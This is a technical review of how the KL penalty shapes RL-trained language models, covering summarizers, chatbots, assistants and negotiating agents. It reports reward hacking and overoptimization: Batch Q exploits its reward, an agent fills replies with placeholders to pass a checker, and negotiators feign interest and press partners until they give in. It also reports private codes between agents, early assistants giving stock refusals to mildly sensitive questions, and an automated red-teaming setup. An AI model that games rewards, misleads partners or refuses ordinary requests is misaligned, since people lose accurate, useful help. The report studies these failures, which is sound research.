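The reward model and the labelers both favored copied sentences, and the policy produced them. The copying, at least, did not show the gap that overoptimization opens between the reward model's predictions and labelers' preferences. The researchers disagreed with the labelers because they had wanted summaries in the model's own words.

The instructions help explain the copying, since they had labelers penalize information that did not appear in the source but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Because the team was collecting labels while the policy trained, it was hard to monitor their quality, and nobody caught the problem in time. OpenAI later said that these labelers often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average.

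The agreement figures are consistent with this. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of four candidates 46% of the time, a labeler and an author 38%, and two authors 61%. On the sentiment task, however, labelers agreed with authors slightly more often than with one another. The samples were small, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the labelers shared a standard for summaries that the authors did not.

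A stronger KL penalty would not have fixed this, because it would have pulled the policy back toward GPT-2, whose summaries were accurate only 6 times in 30. When the team used the supervised model as the starting point and reference model instead, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news. But labelers preferred the copying policies to these for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

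For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers more carefully, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The resulting policies copied about as much as the supervised models. On Reddit posts, about half of the word pairs in their summaries also appeared in the post in the same order. Better labels don't fully explain the limited copying, because these policies also started from supervised models, and doing so had greatly reduced copying in 2019.

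In a comment on nostalgebraist's LessWrong post *on learning to summarize*, the writer Gwern offers another explanation for the improvement, attributing the better results of 2020 mainly to larger models, which learn more from each comparison. Gwern had tried a similar method on music and rated the samples personally, so careless raters were not the problem, but the reward model still failed to learn Gwern's taste. Larger models may well explain part of the overall gain in quality. The explanation is less convincing for copying, because a reward model that learned more efficiently from the 2019 labels would presumably have favored copying even more reliably.

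### Book summaries and a changing reference model

The KL penalty can also weaken when its reference model changes. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize sections of a novel and then summarize those summaries until it had covered the whole book. They used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for most runs, after trying 0.01 and 0.03 earlier. They chose these values informally to keep the KL divergence within a range they considered reasonable.

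The team collected comparisons and trained in repeated rounds, so they considered starting each round from the previous round's policy and using that policy as the reference model too. But reinforcement learning seemed to reduce the variety of the output in unhelpful ways. At one point the model strongly tended to begin summaries with "[X] reflects", where X is presumably a character's name.

If a policy with this habit becomes the new reference model, the penalty no longer discourages the habit and may even help preserve it, since dropping it would now count as divergence. The KL divergence could also be small in every round while the total distance from human writing grew. Wu and colleagues therefore started each round from their most recent supervised policy and used it as the reference model, though they said the problem needed further investigation.

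## What happened in chatbots and assistants?

A chatbot trained without a KL penalty in 2019 answered friendly messages with strings of half-formed questions. Bots trained on the same conversations with a penalty wrote polite, cheerful sentences that did not always fit what the person had said. The evidence on the larger assistants of 2022 is mostly ratings and scores, with few samples from runs with a weak penalty. OpenAI's models got poor ratings when it removed the penalty, while Anthropic used almost no penalty and suspected that it needed none.

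### Learning from recorded conversations

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the KL penalty from the melody experiments to chatbots. The researchers wanted bots to learn from how people react in conversation, because few people rate individual replies. They put more than 40 pretrained chatbots online, recorded 14,232 exchanges and trained new bots on this fixed set. The new bots did not interact with people during training, so the team could check them before anyone talked to them.

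The reward had seven parts. It rose when the person laughed, wrote positively, became more positive over the conversation, typed more words or kept chatting. It also rose when the bot's reply was close in meaning to the person's message, and when the bot asked a question. The test for questions was crude. A reply earned half a point for a word like "how" or "where" and another half for a question mark.

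The bots learned by Q-learning. A Q-value is an estimate of how much reward will follow if the bot adds a certain word to the conversation so far. The basic update rule is

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the next word, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the conversation after the bot adds the word. The rule takes the maximum over every word a′ that could follow, so it assumes that the bot will then choose the word with the highest estimate. The discount factor γ was 0.5, so each step of delay halved the value of a reward.

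Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to give a value that is too high. The bots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. If every word were really worth 0, and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would average about 4. The update rule then passes this error back to the previous word, and from there to earlier ones.

Ordinary Q-learning tends to correct such errors, because the model tries the overrated word, gets a lower reward than estimated and lowers its estimate. Batch Q-learning has only the recorded data, so a reply that nobody tried can keep its inflated value. The 14,232 recorded replies had at most 30 tokens each, or about 430,000 in total, a tiny sample of the possible conversations.

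Jaques and colleagues could compute the reward for recorded replies from what people had typed back, but the bot had to extrapolate the reward for any other reply. A KL penalty helps because it discourages the words for which the bot is least likely to have data. The problem in the summarization experiments was different, because there a reward model overrated strange text.

### What the chatbots said

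Batch Q, the bot without a KL penalty, answered "hey, what's up?" with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and several more fragments. When the person said they wanted to talk, it replied "where did you say to me?" and added "you want to talk to you about you". When the person thanked it for a compliment, it repeated the opening of its first reply. Most of the short phrases are English, and the bot picked up the word "talk" from the conversation, but the phrases do not make sense together.

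Jaques and colleagues say that Batch Q exploited the reward by asking a question in every reply and always using the maximum of 30 tokens. Asking questions directly increased the reward, but none of its seven parts rewarded longer replies, so the length may instead have come from Batch Q overestimating the value of additional words.

A KL-controlled bot answered the same greeting by saying it was glad to see the person and "so happy that you're not alone". Later it said "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think". These are recognizable English sentences, but they are only loosely connected to the conversation, which their cheerful tone partly hides.

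The KL-controlled bots had shifted toward polite, supportive and cheerful language, presumably because people in the recorded conversations had responded well to it. The team noticed this shift and then measured it by counting phrases such as "no worries", "you're not alone" and "looking forward". Because the team chose the phrases after noticing the shift, the counts describe it better than they test for it. They do show that the bots' tone could change clearly even with the penalty. Like the stock praise in the film reviews, friendly phrases were probably already common in the pretrained model's output.

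### Ratings, reward and distance

Ninety paid workers chatted with the bots for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The three KL-controlled versions scored between 13.98 and 14.67 out of 35. The paper lists Batch Q's total as 11.91, but Batch Q's five ratings add up to 10.92, so the total is probably a typo.

The KL-controlled bots had significantly higher total scores than a group made up of Batch Q and two other bots without a KL penalty (F = 4.781, p < .05). This result comes from an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them. Because the test grouped the bots and used only the total score, it supports the general claim that the penalty helped, but not a claim about fluency in particular.

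The KL curves fit this result. Bots trained without a penalty moved away from the pretrained model quickly and kept moving away throughout training, while those trained with a penalty stayed closer to it the whole time.

Batch Q earned less of the reward that depended on people than the KL-controlled bots did. The team combined the parts based on users' reactions and on similarity of meaning into a "human reward", expressed in standard deviations from the average. Batch Q scored −0.005, and the KL-controlled bots scored between 0.004 and 0.061. These differences are tiny, but the unpenalized sentiment policy, in contrast, scored extremely well while writing gibberish. A classifier can give nonsense a high score, whereas a person who receives it is unlikely to laugh or write a long, happy answer.

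One of the two other bots without a KL penalty used more cautious estimates. Its training program ran the network five times with random parts switched off and kept the lowest of the five values. This addressed the overestimation directly, but the bot's total rating was still only 11.07.

The other bot used a version of Batch Constrained Q-learning. For each position, it drew candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest Q-value. Although the pretrained model had proposed every word, this bot got the lowest fluency rating of all, 1.87. Jaques and colleagues explain that its Q-values had become unrealistic for ordinary language, so it chose badly among reasonable candidates.

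Choosing word by word also lets small departures add up. With ten candidates per word, for example, the best-of-N formula allows up to 1.4 nats per word, or 42 nats over a 30-word reply, compared with at most 1.4 nats in total for choosing the best of ten complete replies.

### A second study

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 45,179 exchanges and a somewhat different reward, which now penalized repetition. Eighty new raters talked to each bot for at least six turns. The KL-controlled bots again did better than the others (F = 7.328, p < .005).

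The follow-up also included ratings for the pretrained chatbots, which the earlier paper's table left out. The 2019 and 2020 columns below are for two different pretrained models. "KL-control Ψ" is a version of Q-learning that replaces the hard maximum with a smoother average and so overestimates less.

| Bot | Fluency, 2019 | Diversity, 2019 | Relatedness, 2019 | Fluency, 2020 | Diversity, 2020 | Relatedness, 2020 |
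|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 4.34 | 4.66 | 3.02 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 |
| Batch Q, no penalty | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| KL-control Q | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 |
| KL-control Ψ | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 |

The penalty improved fluency by about a point in the 2019 ratings. In the 2020 ratings, it improved diversity and relatedness but made practically no difference to fluency. Batch Q's diversity rating of 1.15 was close to the lowest possible score. With about 40 ratings per bot, most of these averages have a margin of error of roughly half a point, so the fluency results are less certain than the diversity results.

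No bot trained by reinforcement learning matched its pretrained model in overall ratings. In the 2020 study, the pretrained bot scored 16.03 in total, compared with 12.18 for the better KL-controlled bot and 8.70 for Batch Q. People reacted more warmly to the KL-controlled bots, which received human rewards of 0.10 and 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the pretrained bot. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards did not capture everything that makes a conversation good.

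Even the KL-controlled bots repeated themselves more than the pretrained bot, although the new reward penalized repetition. The team suspects that the dataset was too small and that the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the data.

### Too little penalty and too much

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a much larger assistant, based on GPT-3 and trained on instructions that people had written for earlier models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used essentially the same procedure as for the Reddit summaries, with a default KL coefficient of 0.02. They report in an appendix that human ratings were poor for models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

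The two poor results probably have opposite causes. The model trained with a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the default, had probably learned little from the labelers' preferences, since very high coefficients caused a large drop in reward in a related experiment. Overoptimization probably explains the poor result with a coefficient of 0.

The result with the KL penalty at 0 is more surprising because, during reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight pretraining examples for every reply the model wrote. The KL penalty was still necessary, plausibly because the two act on different text. Pretraining examples preserve the model's ability to continue web pages and books, whereas the KL penalty applies to its replies to users. A model could keep that ability while its replies got worse.

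The KL penalty could not replace the pretraining data either. Reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. Ouyang and colleagues left out the pretraining data, used GPT-3 as the reference model and raised the KL coefficient as high as 2, but the scores did not fully recover. Pretraining data also made training more stable. Without it, all runs of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models diverged once the learning rate went above a certain level.

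The comparison is good evidence that some KL penalty was useful in this setup, but weak evidence about the kind of text the penalty prevented. The appendix includes no samples from the run with a coefficient of 0 and doesn't report how far that model had moved from its reference model. A low average rating could mean gibberish, but it could equally mean fluent replies that were padded, evasive or false.

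### An assistant with almost no penalty

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic's models with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. They report that the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On their scale, a 0.1-point difference changes a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

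The final assistant still wrote readable English. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure, but a model that wrote like Batch Q could not have achieved it.

They did find overoptimization. In one test, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The test can miss errors that both reward models share.

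The team also had crowdworkers compare versions of the assistant from different points in training. The assistant improved considerably, but less than the reward model had predicted. This was partly because the predictions used conversations that other models had begun, while the crowdworkers started new ones with the assistant.

Some earlier policies had a more noticeable problem. They gave the same exaggerated replies to any question that was even slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The training data on harmful requests had encouraged this. The team had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies, which taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what a good answer looks like, so the policies could easily score well with a stock refusal or referral. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly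 solved the problem.

These replies resemble the heavily optimized summarizer's repeated template, though they are in normal English. A stronger KL penalty might have made them less common, but Bai and colleagues attribute them to the balance of the training data.

Bai and colleagues' view of the penalty seems to conflict with OpenAI's result at a coefficient of 0. The reward models may explain some of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for all their policies. Bai and colleagues used reward models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were harder to exploit. For their final assistants, they also retrained the reward models about once a week on comparisons that included the latest policies' replies. The amount of training matters too, since a run that stops early enough may not need a penalty. Bai and colleagues' view is also a conjecture,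 because their paper does not compare coefficients of 0.001 and 0.

### Variety under a weaker penalty

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues measured how the variety of a model's questions changed as they weakened the KL penalty. They trained a 280-billion-parameter model at DeepMind to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. The reward came from a classifier that judged the replies. They weighted the KL penalty by α and the reinforcement learning objective by 1 − α, and tried three values of α.

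With a KL penalty weight of 0.4, 60.5% of the three-word sequences in the questions were unique, close to the 61.6% for the supervised model from which training started. The share fell to 33.3% at 0.35 and 23.3% at 0.3. Between 0.4 and 0.3, the penalty weakened by only about 36% relative to the reinforcement learning objective, while the share of unique sequences fell by more than 60%.

With the KL penalty at its weakest setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply. Most of the published questions are in good English, such as "If you were invisible, how would you get into my office?", but a few are muddled, including one that asks whether the chatbot would rather be "invisible or invisible for a day".

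## What happened to the language of negotiating agents?

Negotiating agents learned from task scores, such as points won in a bargain, without human feedback or a KL penalty. The founding experiment dates from 2017, two years before the sentiment models of Ziegler and colleagues. Other constraints kept its agents' English readable, but people often refused to make deals with them. When the researchers trained both agents in a conversation at once, the language drifted away from English, which later led to a famous and largely mistaken news story. Later experiments gave two agents a shared goal and measured damage to the language's form and meaning separately. A few of these experiments did try a KL penalty.

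### Dividing books, hats and balls

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid pairs of people to bargain by text over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person privately saw how many points each item was worth to them, with the whole collection worth 10. Some items had value for both people, so they could not both score 10. When one of them declared a deal, each separately recorded who would get what. Both scored 0 if their records conflicted or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

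The team collected 5,808 conversations and trained a small recurrent network to imitate them. Unlike GPT-2, this network had no other training text, so it learned all its English from people haggling over three kinds of object. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily, so the team trained it further by having two copies negotiate. One copy learned by REINFORCE, with a reward based only on the points it won and not on its language.

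Two parts of the training setup kept the agent's language close to English. First, the agent negotiated with a frozen copy of the supervised model. If the agent wrote something that this copy could not interpret, the two were likely to record different divisions and score nothing. Second, after every four reinforcement learning updates, the agent received a supervised update on human conversations, which directly moved its wording back toward what people had written.

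Lewis and colleagues also had agents plan ahead, both with and without reinforcement learning. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each (simulations they called rollouts), and sent the message with the highest average score. The table gives each agent's perplexity on the messages people wrote in the test conversations. Its scores count a failed negotiation as 0.

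| Agent | Perplexity | Agreement with the supervised model | Agreement with people | Agent's score against people | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.47 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.86 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts alone | not reported | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Both | not reported | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised perplexity only slightly (about 7%), and the rise may not mean that the agent's English got worse. An agent that bargains differently from people will predict their messages less well even if its own are fluent. People in the test believed they were negotiating with another person, and few seemed to realize they weren't.

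Cooperativeness suffered more. Each change to the supervised model made it reach agreement more often with the simulated partner and less often with people. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The supervised model gave in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. As a result, the agent trained by reinforcement learning earned less from people than the supervised model had. The agent that combined both methods outscored its human partners only because their average had fallen to 4.2. Its own average was no higher than the supervised model's.

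The agent also frustrated people by opening with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer. It used ordinary English words without the commitment they normally express. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had picked up a pattern in the human conversations, where messages with such openings usually came at the end of the negotiation and rarely met with further bargaining.

The team also describes agents feigning interest in worthless items so they could later "compromise" by giving them up. In the published example, two hats were worth all 10 of the agent's points, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The agent offered the ball in exchange for everything else, then settled for the hats. The effect is deceptive, but an agent that had only learned to open with a large demand would have produced the same conversation.

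### Bob and Alice

Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because, according to their paper, updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The paper gives no samples from those runs and doesn't report how well the agents negotiated.

The famous sample of the agents' language reached the public through the press. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) covered the negotiation research on 14 June 2017, the day Facebook announced it. According to International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment*, Facebook gave some of the agents' chatter to the magazine Fast Co. Design. In the lines Netimperative reprinted, an agent called Bob writes "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of periods, and Alice answers "balls have zero to me". The exchange presumably comes from a run in which both agents were learning.

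Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, told Fast Co. Design that the agents drifted from English because the researchers had not included a reward for writing as a person would, according to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017). A frozen partner partly makes up for the missing reward, since it responds sensibly only to language like that in its training data. If the partner is learning too, it can adapt to almost any string, so the pair can abandon English without losing reward.

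At the end of July, several outlets reported that Facebook had shut the agents down after they invented a language, and some suggested it had acted out of fear. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked these reports on 1 August, quoting a Sun article about whether machines were taking over. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* explains that the researchers had only reprogrammed the agents, and that Batra had criticized the coverage in a post on 31 July.

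The paper supports this correction. Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal*, says the team was publishing its research and code at the same time. So the alleged emergency was a training problem that the researchers had already fixed by freezing one agent. They then continued the project and tested the results on people. WTOP's correction is doubtful in one respect, since it quotes a commentator who said Facebook had ended the program because the bots failed to negotiate, when the anchored agents did negotiate, though rather stubbornly.

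It is less clear whether Bob and Alice had developed a working shorthand, as some reports said. They could in principle have used the number of repetitions to signal how many items they wanted. Testing this would require changing the number and checking whether the partner agreed to a different division, but the published accounts describe no such test. The same uncertainty has since arisen over odd wording in reasoning models.

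### Learning what to say without relearning how to write

In the negotiation experiment, reinforcement learning adjusted the probability of every word. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) tests limiting it to the choice of message. The agent first picks a code of ten numbers, each with 20 possible values, which the paper calls a latent action. A second network then turns the code into a sentence. The researchers trained both parts on human conversations, then froze the second network and used reinforcement learning only to improve the choice of code.

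They compared this agent with one trained word by word on the same negotiation task. The word-level agent had the same two anchors as in 2017. The last column of the table shows how many different messages each agent used across all the test scenarios.

| Agent | Perplexity | Score | Agreement | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
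| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent-action, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent-action, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent scored slightly higher using only five different messages. It had learned that the simulated partner would eventually give in if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one sample conversation it writes "I need the hat and ball" three times, and the partner then gives up a hat worth 6 points to it. The sentence is grammatical, so the increase in perplexity to 8.23 seems to come largely from the agent's narrow range. An agent that nearly always writes the same few messages is bad at predicting what people would write.

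The latent-action agent used more kinds of message than before, including questions about what the partner wanted and offers to let the partner have the rest. Freezing the sentence writer preserved the form of the language, and the sample messages make sense in context. However, all the scores come from the simulated partner, so the high agreement rate may not carry over to people, as with the 2017 agents.

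Zhao and colleagues found a more obvious breakdown in a second task, where agents helped users with requests such as finding a train. A program checked whether the replies gave the requested information. Without supervised updates, the word-level agent raised its success rate from 61% to 79% by filling its replies with placeholders for train numbers, days and places in no sensible order. Its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. One supervised update per hundred reinforcement learning updates made the replies readable but limited the success rate. The latent-action agent also reached 79%, and its BLEU score fell only from 19.1 to 12.8.

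### A shared goal and a correct answer

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single correct message, and a strange message may be a tactic. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a cooperative game between two agents in which every message has a reference version. The sender translates a French image caption into English, and the receiver, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both agents start as ordinary translation models. The sender's reward is the probability that the receiver assigns to the correct German translation.

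| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver trained, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained on the task alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, with a language-model reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both trained, with language-model and image rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training on the task alone improved the German but badly degraded the English. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The sender left out the word "man", but the receiver's German still correctly mentioned an older man. In one run, the sender also used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". No training text used the word that way, so the two agents must have settled on it while learning together.

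This is evidence of a private code, which the Bob and Alice exchange lacks, but the code was not particularly good. About three quarters of the improvement in German occurred even with the sender frozen, and the agents did better still when Lee and colleagues rewarded them for staying close to English. The drift was a by-product of the training and was not required by the task.

The language-model reward added a term for how probable the message was under a separate model of English. This is the half of a KL penalty that rewards text likely under the reference model, and the sender's training already included an entropy bonus similar to the other half. But the English model did not take the French caption as input, so the term rewarded plausible English whether or not it matched the caption's meaning.

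The language-model reward repaired the form of the messages without recovering much of their content. When the reference contained "to", senders trained on the task alone also used it 36% of the time, and the reward raised this to 84%. The figure rose only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for messages from which another model could identify the captioned image. Recall rose to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives, while recall of "to" stayed high at 88%. With both rewards, the sender preserved form and more of the meaning, although its English BLEU stayed below the starting level. The image reward by itself raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20.

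### Fluent, accurate and still misunderstood

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. In semantic drift, words no longer match the things they describe, as when an agent uses "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the partner takes a message to mean something a person would not, even if the message is fluent and true.

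The experiments used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must pick it out. The speaker starts as a captioning model, trained on human descriptions of single scenes, and then learns from whether the listener picks the right scene. For the final test, people took the listener's place and made about 400 choices for each speaker.

With the original captioner, people chose the right scene 78% of the time on the harder pairs. After the speaker and listener trained together without a KL penalty, this fell to 62%, and one description read "it is camping" and then repeated "camping" to the end. With a penalty that kept the speaker near the captioner, people chose correctly 69% of the time. The average log probability of a description under a language model was −8.6 for the captioner, −442 without the penalty and −11.8 with it. The share of words in common with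 human captions was 73% for the captioner, 33% without the penalty and 70% with it.

The KL penalty therefore preserved most of the form and much of the meaning, but reward training apparently left the speaker less useful to people than before. The 69% and 78% success rates came from different sessions, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Continuing to train on human captions during the game had a similar result, with people succeeding 69% to 71% of the time.

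The most successful remedy kept the captioner frozen. The captioner wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and training changed only how the speaker chose among them. People then succeeded 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the version. The best version included its own model of how the listener would respond. This method preserved form well and meaning fairly well, though one version still wrote "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground.

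Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether pragmatic drift could occur when every available message was fluent and true. They replaced the captioner's sentences with captions that people had written for the right scene. When reward training changed only the choice of caption, people succeeded 92% of the time and the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the images, the listener's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%.

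In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which one was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly because the two agents had come to use that sentence for some other difference between the scenes. Keeping the text close to human writing cannot prevent this, since the text is already human writing.

A speaker cannot form such agreements with a frozen listener. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener to respond to well-chosen human captions, froze it, and then retrained several speakers with it. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalized speaker, but only from 86% to 87% with the best of the speakers that chose among candidates. The 2017 negotiators had a frozen partner for much the same reason. Their results show that an agent can still exploit the ways a frozen partner differs from a person.

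### Repeated imitation

A frozen partner or captioner also limits what the agents can learn. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead let every part of the system change, but in short cycles. In each cycle, a copy of the current agent, the teacher, trains on the task for a few thousand steps. The original, the student, then briefly imitates sentences the teacher writes and becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

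The idea comes from studies of how languages pass between generations. A learner that sees few examples tends to learn the regular parts of a language and miss the irregular ones. If the student is trained briefly enough, it should keep the teacher's progress on the task while losing some of the strange usage. The method needs no human text after the initial training.

Lu and colleagues tested it on the French, English and German game. They measured form by negative log-likelihood under a language model, where lower means more ordinary English. They measured meaning by how often another model could use the English message to pick the right image out of 20.

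| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, with a limit on length | 26.9 | 23.4 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Task plus supervised updates | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning preserved both form and meaning and scored best on the task. Supervised updates on human translations did about as well, preserving meaning slightly better and form slightly worse. The length limit left the English almost as badly formed as before but preserved most of the information about the image.

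These averages don't show some of the failures. Given a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, the sender trained only on the task produced a long run of "th". The sender trained with supervised updates produced "a man's being a kind of a kind of a kind", and the one trained with seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". All the methods did poorly on uncommon words.

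In a comparison reported in the appendix of the seeded iterated learning paper, 22 people strongly preferred both anchored methods to training on the task alone. When they could see the French, they also preferred the anchored methods to the original translator about 60% of the time, but the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. A 2023 review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, mistakenly says that nobody evaluated seeded iterated learning with people.

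Lu and colleagues also explain how supervised updates are related to the KL penalty. If h is the distribution of human text and π is the policy, the divergence from one to the other is

KL(h, π) = Σ h(y) log h(y) − Σ h(y) log π(y)

Training cannot change the first sum. It can reduce the divergence only by raising the probability that the policy gives to human text, which is what a supervised update does. The usual KL penalty reverses the two distributions, so it penalizes the policy for writing text that the reference model would not. A policy can satisfy the supervised term fairly well by keeping human sentences reasonably probable, while still putting some probability on nonsense.

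When the team tried the penalty in its usual direction, both task performance and language were worse than with no anchor. They blame the entropy part of the penalty, which encouraged the sender to explore. Without that part, the agents did better than unanchored ones but still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. The choice of reference model may also have mattered. The team used a general model of image captions that was not given the French, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues' penalty, which did help, used the speaker's own starting model.

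In the follow-up *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the English of agents trained with supervised updates suddenly got much worse after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the supervised and task updates began to push the sender's parameters in opposing directions. Giving the human text more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the task score. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it became worse at predicting human translations. Adding supervised updates to the teacher's training avoided the collapse and recovered part of that loss.

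### When only the meaning can change

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) ruled out structural drift by limiting an instructor model to 500 fixed sentences, taken from human-written instructions. An executor model responded to these instructions by controlling an army in a strategy game. Both models first learned to imitate human players, then trained together to win. Their win rate against scripted opponents rose from 30% to 66%, but the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one in the instruction. It was especially likely to confuse swordsmen with the slightly stronger spearmen, a mistake that helped it win.

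The proposed remedy was to train one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths. Jacob and colleagues worked out why this might help in a much simpler game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor has to push red for the triangle and blue for the square. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message and e the probability that the executor obeys it as written. Training then changes them at these rates:

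change in i ∝ e − ½, and change in e ∝ i − ½

Suppose the executor initially obeys with probability e = 0.6, but the instructor sends the right message with probability i = 0.3. Then e falls faster than i rises, and the pair end up with a perfect score and a code in which "push red" means blue. Jacob and colleagues proved that this happens whenever i + e starts below 1.

Multitask training adds a second instructor that starts out the same but plays a game with the correct buttons reversed. Because a message that is wrong in one game is right in the other, the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out at first. The executor's initial tendency to obey then pulls both instructors toward the English meanings. In this simple game, that eliminates semantic drift as long as the executor's e starts above ½.

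In the full strategy game, the improvement was only partial. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, added up across unit names, totaled 2.98 after ordinary training and 1.98 after multitask training, where 0 would mean the executor never built the wrong unit. When paired with an instructor trained only to imitate people, the multitask executor won 61% of games and the ordinary one won 48%. With three times as much training for both executors, the gap narrowed to 67% against 59%.

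## Why does a weak penalty produce this kind of text?

When the KL penalty is weak, whether the policy learns to write a text depends almost entirely on the text's score, and some strange text usually scores higher than every good one. A short formula gives the best policy for each penalty strength, and it shows that this policy can switch quite suddenly from good writing to gibberish as the penalty weakens. The formula doesn't explain why scorers overrate strange text, or how training finds text that the reference model would almost never write.

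### The best policy for a given penalty

For each prompt x, training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π, ρ)

The policy that does this is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Rearranging the formula gives

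r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this in place of the reward in J leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

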